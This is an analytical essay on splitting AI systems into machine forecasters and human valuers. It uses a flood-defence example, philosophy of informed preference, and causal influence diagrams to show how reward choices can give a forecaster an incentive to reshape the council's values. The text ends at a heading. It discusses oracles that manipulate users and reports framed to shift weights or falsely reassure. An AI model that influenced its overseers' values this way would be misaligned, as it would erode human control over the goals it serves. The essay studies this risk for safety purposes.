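# When AI Forecasts Change the Values of the People Who Judge Them

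## The proposal that AI forecasts and people judge

The prediction-evaluation split is a design for AI systems in which a machine, the forecaster, predicts what would follow from each available action, and a person or group, the valuer, judges which of those consequences they want. The valuer's judgement settles the choice. For example, a town council splits the work this way when it uses a model to forecast what each of two flood defences would do, reads the forecasts and then votes.

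Safety researchers have proposed versions of the design since at least 2012. Economists use a similar one to describe what firms do with machine learning. A recent and detailed version is Scientist AI, a research programme led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The design works as intended only if reading the forecast does not change the valuer's standards of judgement. A council that reads the model's answer should learn more about floods. If it also comes to care less about the people whose houses stand in the way, the model has influenced the council's goals, which the design leaves to people to choose.

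### Why safety researchers want the split

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals. A system that competently pursues almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. It is very hard to specify a goal that would stay harmless when pursued this way. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without going through every possible case.

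The split avoids that task because a forecaster needs an accurate account of how the world works but not of what would be good. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed by that definition because its designers built it to win. A classifier trained only to fit its observations is not goal-directed, though it would become so if someone made it count one class of object twice as heavily as another. A pure forecaster is like the unmodified classifier because it gives the probability of a flood without preferring either outcome.

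People also keep deciding which goals to pursue. If a town cares more about its old streets than the engineers expected, the council can vote differently without anyone retraining the AI. People can also check a forecast against later events, at least for the action they take, but no later event can show whether an AI was right about how to weigh lives against old streets.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

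The oldest of these proposals in the safety literature is the "oracle". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) described an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges in controlling even this limited system. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argued that a central challenge is that most oracles would have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers.

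Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even for an AI whose values a hundred leading experts had checked. He recommended "tool AI" instead, which he considered different from an oracle. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some parameter and displays it with the likely intermediate outcomes, whereas an agent would carry the action out. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes and shows the best one for the user to take or ignore, and which has no reason to trick anybody. This division of labour is slightly looser than one in which the AI only forecasts and people do all the judging, because the software ranks the routes, but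 the user can change the parameters and ask again.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) reached the same division from economics in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They treated recent machine learning as a fall in the cost of prediction, and asked how this affects the value of the human skill used alongside it. They called this skill judgement, by which they meant working out how good or bad each action would be in each state of the world. A bank can buy a prediction of whether a card payment is fraudulent, but it still has to work out how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to turn away an honest customer.

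In 2025, Bengio and colleagues brought the idea back to safety research with Scientist AI, a proposed system that builds theories to explain its data and gives the probability of any answer to any question. Used as a guardrail on other AI systems, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms, and the decision to allow the action would follow "our risk tolerances". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) added a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The argument relies on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's published predictions are never used to select or update it. They see earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a finished superintelligence, while they want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

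### The formula and its hidden assumption

The split has a compact mathematical form. Let *a* stand for an action and *o* for an outcome. Let p(o|a) be the probability of *o* given *a*, and u(o) a number for how good the valuer judges *o* to be. The rule is then:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σₒ p(o|a) u(o)

Under this rule, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. The forecaster supplies the probabilities (p) and the valuer supplies the values (u). Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a liver scan. Software reports that a mass has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still work out the value of doing a biopsy and of doing nothing in each case.

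Nothing in u(o) refers to the report through which the valuer learned p. Call that report *m*, meaning the words, their order, the numbers and any pictures. In the version of the formula that Agrawal and colleagues use, a prediction enters as a signal that updates the probabilities of the various states, and the payoff from an action in a given state is the same whatever the signal was. For a bank and its card payments that is a natural simplification. For a choice between lives and homes it is a substantial claim about human psychology. If the claim fails, the valuer is working with u(o;m), a value that depends on the report as well as on the outcome, and the rule becomes:

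choose the action *a* that maximises Σₒ p(o|a) u(o;m)

Two reports with identical probabilities can now lead to different choices.

Some dependence on *m* is harmless. A gloomy report might lower the valuer's opinion of every outcome by the same amount, or a vivid one might stretch all the differences between outcomes by the same factor. Neither changes which action ranks highest, because the probabilities for each action add up to one, so every action's total shifts or stretches alike. The split can fail when the report changes how outcomes compare with each other.

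Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would compute the probability of an event separately from the probability of choosing particular words to describe it. This keeps the wording from affecting the probability p, but it can't protect the value u in the same way, because the person judging the event knows it only through a description.

A harder difficulty is that u may not exist until the valuer is asked for it. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues build, a safe action has a known payoff, and a risky one has a payoff that is either higher or lower. The decision maker doesn't know which, but can discover it through effortful thought. Psychologists who study choice often describe constructed preferences instead, which people form while answering a question. Few people have a settled view on how many demolished houses would be too many to save one stranger. If the valuer forms that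 view on the spot, partly from the report, there may be no u(o) to distort, only a u(o;m) for each way of presenting the matter. It would then be unclear which report, if any, drew out what the valuer really wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose a council must choose between two flood plans. Plan A would prevent 10 deaths and require the demolition of 200 homes. Plan B would prevent 4 deaths and require the demolition of 20. Everybody accepts the figures, and for simplicity they are certain (if they were not, average figures would do just as well, because the score below only adds and subtracts). The council judges each plan by

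value = w × deaths prevented − (1 − w) × tens of homes lost

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on preventing deaths.

| Weight on deaths (w) | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0 | 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2 | B |
| 0.75 | 7.5 − 5.0 = 2.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | tie |
| 0.80 | 8.0 − 4.0 = 4.0 | 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8 | A |

Plan A prevents six more deaths than plan B but loses 180 more homes, or 30 homes for each extra life saved. A council with a weight of 0.75 will give up 30 homes to prevent a death, so the plans tie. At 0.7 it will give up only about 23 and prefers plan B, while at 0.8 it will give up 40 and prefers plan A.

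Suppose the forecaster could write either of two reports. One opens with the ten people who would live and puts the homes in a table near the back. The other opens with a map of the streets due for demolition. Both contain the same four correct numbers. If the council started at 0.7 and the first report moves it to 0.8, its choice flips from B to A. Checking the forecasts against what later happened would not reveal the difference between the reports, because both would score the same for accuracy. Making the forecaster more accurate would not prevent the flip either.

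The arithmetic shows only that such a flip is possible. Experiments would have to measure whether the order of a report shifts real people's weights by a tenth, a hundredth or not at all. A small shift changes the decision only when the plans' scores are already close. A council that starts at a weight of 0.5 gives plan A a score of −5 and plan B a score of 1, and it would take a much larger shift to move its weight past 0.75.

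### Beliefs, weights and lasting values

A forecast can change people in several ways, and the split permits only some of them.

Belief change is a change in what the valuer thinks will happen. Suppose a council with a weight of 0.8 assumes that plan A would prevent 6 deaths. Plan A then scores 0.8 and plan B scores 2.8, so the council prefers B. When the council reads that the true figure is 10, plan A's score rises to 4.0 and the council switches to plan A. The forecaster's purpose is to change beliefs in this way, and nobody has grounds to complain if the forecast is accurate.

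Weight change is a change in how much one consequence counts against another in a judgement while beliefs stay fixed, as when the council raises a weight from 0.7 to 0.8. It is the main suspected cause of framing effects, which are changes in choice or judgement caused by describing the same consequences differently. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997), in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, distinguish framing from traditional theories of persuasion because those theories focus on belief change. The two terms are not interchangeable, because a framing effect can also result from a change in beliefs, for instance if councillors take the prominence of the deaths as a hint that the engineers are surer of that figure than of the other.

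Lasting value change is a change in what the valuer cares about that persists after the forecast is out of view. Suppose that a year later the same council is deciding on a road scheme without a forecast. The change is lasting if the flood report still causes the council to trade homes against lives at the new rate, and temporary if the council has returned to the old one. Even a temporary shift can do harm, since the council may demolish homes before it wears off. But a lasting change also affects decisions the forecaster had no part in, and it removes the council's old standard for judging whether the change was good.

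In practice, the kinds of change are easy to confuse. Suppose the report mentions that most of the 200 homes have stood empty for years. The council will then mind each demolition less, because it cares about families losing their homes and now expects fewer of them to do so. An observer who saw only the vote might wrongly conclude that the council's weight on housing had dropped. To tell a weight change from a belief change, an investigator has to find out what people believed as well as what they chose.

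A weight change can be an improvement. Councillors who had never thought about the tenants may be grateful afterwards for a report that made them do so. But the formula gives the forecaster only p, so a forecaster that changes people's values has gone beyond its assigned role, whether it makes those values better or worse.

Performative prediction, in which publishing a prediction alters the outcome it is about, is a separate problem. If residents read the forecast of flood deaths and move to higher ground, fewer of them drown. The forecast has then changed p, but it may not have changed anyone's values. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this by letting the system model the publication of a forecast as another event with consequences. That does not by itself solve the problem of forecasts changing u.

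### Influence and the incentive to influence

A report influences the valuer whenever reading it changes the valuer. An influence incentive exists only when a system's objective makes changing the valuer part of every best policy. Suppose the makers of the flood model reward it according to how often councils adopt the plan it ranks first. If changing the council's weights would raise that score more than anything else would, the objective contains an influence incentive. If they instead reward the model only for the accuracy of its figures on past floods, changing anyone's weights would not raise its score. Its report may still change them, because some figure has to come first on the page and the order can affect how readers weigh the figures.

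Bengio and colleagues base their 2026 design on a similar distinction, between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence outcomes. A predictor can forecast the effects of its own published answers without having chosen those answers for their effects. Their safety argument therefore covers harm from goals hidden inside the predictor, but not harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse an honest predictor.

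The distinction removes the more frightening part of the problem, because a system with an incentive to change people will, if it is capable enough, search for whatever changes them most. Without that incentive, a system can change people only by accident, and such accidents will often be small and point in different directions. But they need not cancel out. If a single forecaster advises a thousand councils and always lists deaths first, any effect this has on the councils' values will be in the same direction. Human engineers also slant their memos, usually without meaning to, but they don't all slant them the same way.

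### What different kinds of evidence can show

Taken literally, the claim that u does not depend on *m* is easy to refute with one sound experiment in which the same forecasts, believed equally, lead to different choices. The designs can tolerate some dependence, so it matters more how large it is, which decisions it affects, how long it lasts, and whether the system has anything to gain from it. Answering all four questions requires more than one method.

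Philosophical argument can establish whether the assumption makes sense. It bears on whether anyone could describe consequences without already evaluating them, and on whether there is a fact about what the person judging wanted before reading the report. But it can't establish how much a description's slant affects judgments. Even if no description is perfectly neutral, the slant may never change what anyone decides.

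Formal analysis of incentives can prove that every best policy for a given objective changes the values of the people who judge the forecasts, or that another objective doesn't require such a change. These results are exact for the objective as written. They don't show that a particular trained system has found the best policy, and they don't cover influence that serves no objective.

Laboratory experiments are the most direct test. Researchers can keep the numbers fixed, randomly assign descriptions to people and attribute any difference in choices to the wording. If they also ask what participants expect to happen, they can begin to separate weight change from belief change. Most of these experiments take place in one sitting, so they provide little evidence about lasting values unless researchers test the same people again weeks later. The choices are also often hypothetical, and the wording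 might influence a real council more or less than it influences participants.

Researchers can train an AI system in simulation, rewarding it for the approval of a simulated valuer whose preferences can shift. They can then see whether the system learns to shift those preferences, and whether a different reward prevents this. But the researchers wrote the rule by which the simulated valuer changes, so the results are evidence about what a training method produces if people change in that way. Evidence about how real people change has to come from other studies.

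Records from courts, online platforms and chatbots involve real stakes and cover long periods, which laboratory studies lack, so they are the most likely place to find lasting value change outside a long follow-up study. They are also the hardest to interpret, because usually nobody assigned the forecasts at random and the records tend to include decisions without the beliefs behind them. A judge who starts detaining more defendants after seeing risk scores may have learned that defendants are more dangerous than they look, or may now give public safety more weight relative to liberty. The detention figures would look the same in both cases.

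## Whether consequences can be described neutrally

In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated a human version of the prediction-evaluation split. They asked whether scientists who advise others can report the facts and leave every value judgement to those who act on them. The debate produced a strong case for reporting probabilities, but the participants said little about how to describe the outcomes. Philosophers took up that problem later, when they tried to define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed.

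A description can be neutral in two senses. It is value-free if producing it required no value judgement. It is neutral in effect if it changes the reader's beliefs without changing their weights or lasting values. A description can be neutral in one sense but not the other. An automatic gauge reading might frighten a councillor into caring more about floods, and a forecaster might use a value judgement to choose what to report without changing anyone's weights. The split between forecasting and judging depends mainly on neutrality in effect.

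### Rudner and Jeffrey on scientific advice

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do their work without making value judgments. Others had already argued this by pointing out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their biases to the laboratory. Rudner thought these arguments were too weak, because opponents could answer that the choice of a problem comes before the science begins and that bias is a fault to be reduced.

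Rudner started instead from the assumption that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

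A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, L the loss from accepting it if it is false, and M the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)L and rejecting has an expected loss of pM, so accepting is better when

p > L / (L + M)

If wrongly passing the drug is 99 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the threshold is 0.99. If wrongly passing the buckles is only twice as bad as wrongly discarding them, the threshold is about 0.67. Evidence helps estimate the probability p, but L and M are value judgments about how bad each error would be.

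Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose that tests on a batch of polio vaccine give some probability that it is free of active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a vet is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, in which case a single verdict would mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would be wrong for every less demanding use. The scientist can avoid the conflict by giving both of them the probability and letting each apply their own utilities, which is the prediction-evaluation split with a scientist as the forecaster.

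Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has made a value judgement after all. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

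The logic of Rudner's rejoinder seems weak. Someone can be 90% confident of rain without first asking whether they have enough evidence that they are 90% confident. Likewise, a program can calculate and print 0.9 without accepting any claim about that number.

The rejoinder is stronger as a point about practice. Someone had to decide how much data to collect and when to stop checking, and they would reasonably take more care with a vaccine than with belt buckles. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion on pragmatic grounds, including the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who must report a probability of 0.64 as either "likely" or "uncertain" can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

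Rudner's argument, in its practical form, is a reason to doubt that a forecast can be value-free. But the values it concerns affect the forecast probability, p. They may make a forecast too rough for some purposes or too cautious in one direction, and people can look for such faults by comparing forecasts with events. The argument does not show that reading a forecast changes how much weight anyone gives to the consequences.

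### Choices that remain in a report of probabilities

Even if Jeffrey is right and the forecaster gives the flood council excellent probabilities, the forecaster still has to choose which outcomes to report, in what order, in how much detail and in which words.

Either flood plan would change more things than any report could list, including the death toll, the bus routes and the places where birds nest. The facts alone don't determine which changes are important, so whoever writes the report needs a standard of relevance, and that standard reflects a view about what matters. Rudner's opponents could say that choosing a problem comes before the science, but choosing which consequences to report is part of a forecaster's job. If the report leaves out the nesting sites and no councillor thinks of them, they won't affect the decision, however much the councillors care about birds.

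An omission of this kind leaves a gap in the council's beliefs. The other choices can affect weights even when beliefs are complete:

- **Order.** The report can open with the deaths or with the homes, as in the flood example.
- **Detail.** A table can give the 200 homes one line or break them down by street over twenty lines. If the council already knows the streets, the longer table tells it nothing new.
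- **Vocabulary.** "Demolishing homes" and "clearing housing stock" can refer to the same event. The drier phrase isn't automatically the neutral one, since it may lead readers to care less about the homes than they would if they visited one.

Every report selects and arranges facts, and the facts alone do not determine the selection, so every report rests on some judgement of what matters. I see no good way to resist this as an argument against value-free description.

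 It leaves neutrality in effect open, however.

A council can decide which consequences are relevant by listing beforehand the ones it cares about. This leaves the judgement of what matters to the council, as the split between forecaster and valuer requires, but councillors can't ask about consequences they have never thought of. The forecaster can also list the consequences in a different order for different councillors, so that whatever comes first does not push every vote the same way. This balances the effect of order across the council, but no single copy of the report becomes neutral.

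Neutrality in effect is hard to define when people construct their preferences as they read. A councillor who first forms a weight while reading a report has no earlier weight to compare it with, so we would need some other standard to call one report distorting and another faithful.

### What people would want if fully informed

Full-information theories offer such a standard. They hold, roughly, that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt gave an influential version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, represented in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. He counted a desire as rational if it survived this process. Brandt described the process as value-free reflection, but *Brandt's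 Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, argues that it assumes values because it ranks analysis and self-scrutiny above emotion and spontaneity. The chapter treats these assumptions as unobjectionable because, it argues, rational dialogue requires them.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, made the informed person an adviser. He pairs an ordinary person, A, with A+, who has the same starting psychology but complete and vivid knowledge and faultless reasoning about means and ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what A+ would want for A, rather than for himself, because their needs differ. A+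 has no use for more information, for instance, while A may badly need it.

If a theory like this worked, we could define a report as faithful or slanted by whether it moved the councillors towards or away from what they would want if they knew everything. Framing effects would come from ignorance, and more information would tend to remove them.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch questioned the reason for idealising a person's wants at all. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to track. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to replace the battery. Full-information theorists think that a person's wants determine what is good for them, so Enoch asked why they should prefer improved wants to actual ones. Sobel sets out and answers this challenge in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

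Sobel replied that information shows people what an option is really like. In a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream, the person cleanses their palate between flavours and the testers vary the order of the samples. The testers do this so that the person responds to the ice cream rather than to leftover toothpaste, and they needn't think that one flavour is objectively best.

The reply suggests that order effects are sometimes just noise, which a good procedure can remove. The reply is strongest when people can sample what they are choosing. A councillor can't sample ten deaths or the loss of someone else's home, and has to rely on a representation of them.

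### One set of facts, many representations

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways. The objection matters for AI forecasts because it applies even to a reader who knows everything. It can be put in four steps:

1. What people want depends on how they represent the facts as well as on which facts they know.
2. Any set of facts has many accurate representations, which differ in medium, order and vividness.
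3. The facts do not make one of these the correct representation.
4. So there may be no single answer to what someone would want if fully informed.

The first step is a psychological claim that experiments on framing effects can test. Railton concedes much of it in his notes. He says that giving someone the information needed to idealise their interests may change the psychology being studied, and that theorists need a "perturbation theory" to allow for this. He also argues that many small changes in belief might add up to the wants of A+, but only if their order doesn't affect the result, which he admits is a big "if".

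The second step is hard to deny, so most of the dispute concerns the third. Vividness has no obvious ideal level, though Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" seems to imply that one representation is best. Requiring equal vividness for every consequence doesn't help much, because rules that are equal in some sense can produce very different reports. If each kind of consequence gets one paragraph, the report has one paragraph on the deaths that plan A prevents and one on the homes it destroys. If each person and each home gets a paragraph, the report has 10 paragraphs on lives and 200 on homes.

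A more promising answer is to show people several representations and see what weight they settle on. Suppose the report that opens with deaths leaves the council with a weight of 0.8, and the report that opens with the map leaves it with 0.7. If reading both brings the council to 0.78, whichever it reads first, it has some reason to treat 0.78 as its informed weight and choose plan A. If it ends at 0.8 after one order and 0.7 after the other, reading both reports has not settled the choice. Railton can accept some cases like this, because his theory allows several sets of wants to be equally good for a person. The argument therefore shows that full information might not determine an answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that it happens in any particular decision.

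The same problem becomes harder when people have to compare whole ways of life. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because some lives can be understood only by living them. If an idealised person lived them one after another, memories of the earlier lives would affect how they experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers a worldly life, for example, can't find out what an innocent one is like. If the person forgot each life before starting the next, they would have a separate verdict from within each life and would still need a way to weigh those verdicts.

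Connie Rosati made two related objections in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, an informed adviser's preferences may lack authority for the person being advised. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how it hurts friends to hear their faults listed, but someone who lacks empathy may not care what such an adviser wants for them, much as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Second, such an adviser may be impossible. Appreciating a life of sympathy from the inside takes a different character from appreciating a life of determined insensitivity, and an adviser who could do both would be too changeable to have a settled personality from which to prefer either life.

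Norlin thought Rosati had shown problems with the idea of such an adviser but had not proved one impossible. He also noted that her arguments apply to theories that demand all the facts, and might not apply to one that asks only for what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answered part of the authority objection by counting personal ideals among a person's motives, so that the informed self starts with them too. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either struggles to explain why its verdicts should bind the person or becomes circular.

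Norlin's more modest standard suits a council better, because councillors don't need to experience two hundred lives before voting on a flood defence. But the standard is limited to what people can take in, so somebody has to choose which facts to include, and that choice becomes more important.

### Frames that reveal reasons

Some changes of weight are improvements. José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Rational Framing Effects* that one frame can bring out a genuine reason that another leaves in the background. His example is Macbeth, who prefers doing his feudal duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, although he knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational together, because each description draws attention to something that bears on the choice.

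Standard decision theory doesn't allow people to value an outcome differently under descriptions they know to be equivalent. A second, practical objection is that Macbeth's preferences don't settle what he should do, since he must still decide how much ambition should count against loyalty. Even so, Bermúdez's argument undermines the idea that the plainest report is always the fairest. "Plan A prevents ten deaths" and "plan A breaks up a neighbourhood" may both be true, and a report that gives only one of them leaves out a reason for or against the plan.

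This suggests a rough way to separate good weight changes from bad ones, which is to ask whether the person would stand by the change after learning what caused it. A councillor who learns that the map changed her mind might say that it made her think about the tenants, and stand by the change. If she learns that she was moved because the deaths came on page one, she would probably want to reconsider. The test is imperfect because people are good at inventing respectable reasons after the fact.

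Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives a case in which vividness seems to help. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano, though he knows that the money would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to give the money away. It would be odd to insist that his first, less vivid view was the neutral one. But the paper also argues that nobody can forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions.

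### Telling insight from manipulation

Carlsmith asks how to tell insight from what he calls mind-hacking. Suppose you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to you. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You now regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it you would think you had discovered a better way to live, and no fact in the book settles which view is right.

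One proposed test is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. An orator who could persuade you of anything gives you little reason to trust your new opinions. Carlsmith finds this test too narrow. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually think they have been manipulated. Other influences might work only because of their content and still seem like hijacking.

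The difficulty arises because people's values are mixed together with their beliefs and habits. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose goal, to make paperclips, is written in a known place in its program. Engineers could give this robot any amount of information and then check that the goal was still the same, but a person's values aren't written in a place where anyone could check them. Full-information theories use idealisation to work out what those values are, so they can't also require that idealisation leave them unchanged.

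Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealisation: independently of the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealised attitudes. He thinks all three have problems. The third risks being circular, because it needs an idealisation to choose an idealisation. These arguments count against a single authoritative standard of neutrality, but they leave open whether people could agree that particular influences are unacceptable.

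In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, Ammann judges a value change by its process instead of its result. On this account, a change is illegitimate when the person cannot direct it and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes their ability to do so. The main example is a platform that shapes what its users like through the order of its recommendations. The users take no active part in the change, and the design makes it harder for them to correct. The account has an advantage for AI forecasts because an investigator can apply it without knowing what the councillors would want if they knew everything. The investigator can check whether the councillors could see how the report was put together, ask for a different version, or consult someone else before voting.

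The test has a gap, however, because a council that has come to care less about homes may be able to reverse the change but not want to. Whether it should want to depends on values that the report has already altered. A commenter on Ammann's post raised the broader difficulty that even a well-intentioned designer would struggle to specify exactly which value changes are legitimate.

The same commenter favoured comparing a person's values with those they would have had without the AI system. This gives weight to the earlier values and could stop a system from leading people into states they would otherwise have judged badly. But the commenter acknowledged that it might also prevent good changes that only the system would have brought about. If the councillors would not have thought about the tenants without the forecast, their new concern counts as a departure under this comparison.

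### Preferences about preferences

People often have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences, and these might show which changes they would welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would presumably welcome a recommendation that changed his tastes.

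Ashton and Franklin add that people care how their preferences change. Most are glad for their preferences to develop through knowledge and experience but object to someone else deliberately changing them without permission. They therefore suggest asking for consent. A system that could predict how a recommendation would affect someone's preferences could warn them before showing it, a little like a film classification. A forecaster might similarly tell a council that people who see the demolition map first tend to give homes more weight.

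The proposal fits the split well, because it leaves the valuer to judge changes in values as well as consequences. But it can lead to a regress. We consult the council's meta-preferences to find out whether a change in its weights is welcome. The report may have changed those too, and we would then have to consult preferences about meta-preferences to judge that change, and so on. Ashton and Franklin allow for arbitrarily high levels of preference. They also concede that a system could aim to change someone's meta-preferences so that the change in their ordinary preferences appears legitimate.

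The regress would be harmless if reports had less effect at each higher level. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But they note that some experiences, such as chronic illness, can change meta-preferences, and they leave open how easily a recommender system could do so. The definition of a meta-preference doesn't guarantee that any level stays fixed.

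A council could stop the regress by recording its meta-preferences before it reads the report. It might agree to let maps and interviews with tenants change its weights, but not repetition or page order. Afterwards, it could check any changes in its weights against the record. Carlsmith holds that people have to choose which processes and which hypothetical selves to treat as authoritative, and a written record is one way of choosing. But the council would be choosing before it had learned anything from the report, and might later have good reason to revise the record.

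## When a system gains from changing the person who judges

Whether a forecaster gains by changing the council's weights depends on what its makers reward. Researchers have studied this with diagrams that trace how a system's choices affect its reward, and with models of repeated choice in which the person giving the reward can change.

### How causal influence diagrams work

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows. Each node is a decision by the system, a reward, or a chance event, which covers anything else that can vary. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a program that recommends how many calories to eat. The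 recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the reward. Physical activity affects fitness, but the program can't observe that activity and relies on a step count instead.

In the flood case, the report is the decision. One arrow runs from the report to the council's weights, another from the weights to the vote, and a third from the vote to the damage from later floods. The forecaster's makers choose which nodes have arrows to the reward.

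Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists, roughly, when controlling some variable is a means to a higher reward. They proved a simple test for it. A diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a chain of arrows runs

decision → … → X → … → reward

A system gains from changing the council's weights only if its report can change them and they in turn affect its reward. Rainfall fails the first condition, because it affects flood damage but no report can change it.

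The definition behind the test compares two rewards. Let U be the total reward, and let U(X_d) be the reward if X took the value it would have under a decision *d*, with *d* changing nothing else. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E is the average reward when the system follows that policy, given what it has observed.

Suppose the system's reward in the flood example is the council's satisfaction, measured by the score the council gives its chosen plan using the weights it holds by then. A report that opens with the lives saved moves the weight on deaths to 0.8, and the council picks plan A, which it scores at 4.0. A report that opens with the demolition map leaves the weight at 0.7, and the council picks plan B, which it scores at 2.2. The best policy is to open with the lives saved. If the council received that report but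 held the weight it would have had after seeing the map, the reward would fall from 4.0 to 2.2, so the system has an incentive to control the weights.

If no chain passes through a variable, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. A chain shows only that some numbers would create the incentive, and the real ones may not. For example, if both layouts had left the council at 0.7, the arrows would be the same, but the forecaster would gain nothing by choosing between them. A diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it has to know which variables affect which.

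### Three ways to reward a forecaster

The safest of the obvious rewards is accuracy on outcomes the report cannot affect, such as past floods whose records the makers withheld from the forecaster. The council's weights do not affect this reward, so the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive to change them.

Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the makers wait to see what happens and score only the forecast for the plan that the council adopts. The chain of effects now runs from the report to the weights, the vote, the flood damage and then the reward. If the effects of plan B are easier to predict, the forecaster would score higher by making the council care more about homes, so that it picks plan B. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues found the same kind of chain for a question-answering system whose answers people read before the event. Self-fulfilling forecasts also arise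 this way.

The valuer's rating of the report is a worse reward. Councillors rate a report using the weights they hold after reading it, so the report can affect its rating by changing those weights. A report that made them care intensely about deaths might seem more important and earn a higher mark than one that left their weights unchanged. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system can raise its reward by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

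A forecaster rewarded for the valuer's later satisfaction could gain by changing the valuer's weights, though this reward may sound more responsible because it takes account of how the decision turned out. The weights affect satisfaction in two ways. They influence the vote and therefore its results, and the council also uses them to judge those results. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the council's score for plan B from 2.2 to 3.2, so the forecaster could gain a full point without saving one more life or home.

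The valuer's beliefs also lie on these chains. This is partly what the makers want, since a council with correct beliefs will usually make choices it is happier with. But a rating given straight after reading also rewards false reassurance, and the arrows don't show whether the system is correcting the council's beliefs or falsely reassuring it.

### A model in which the valuer can change

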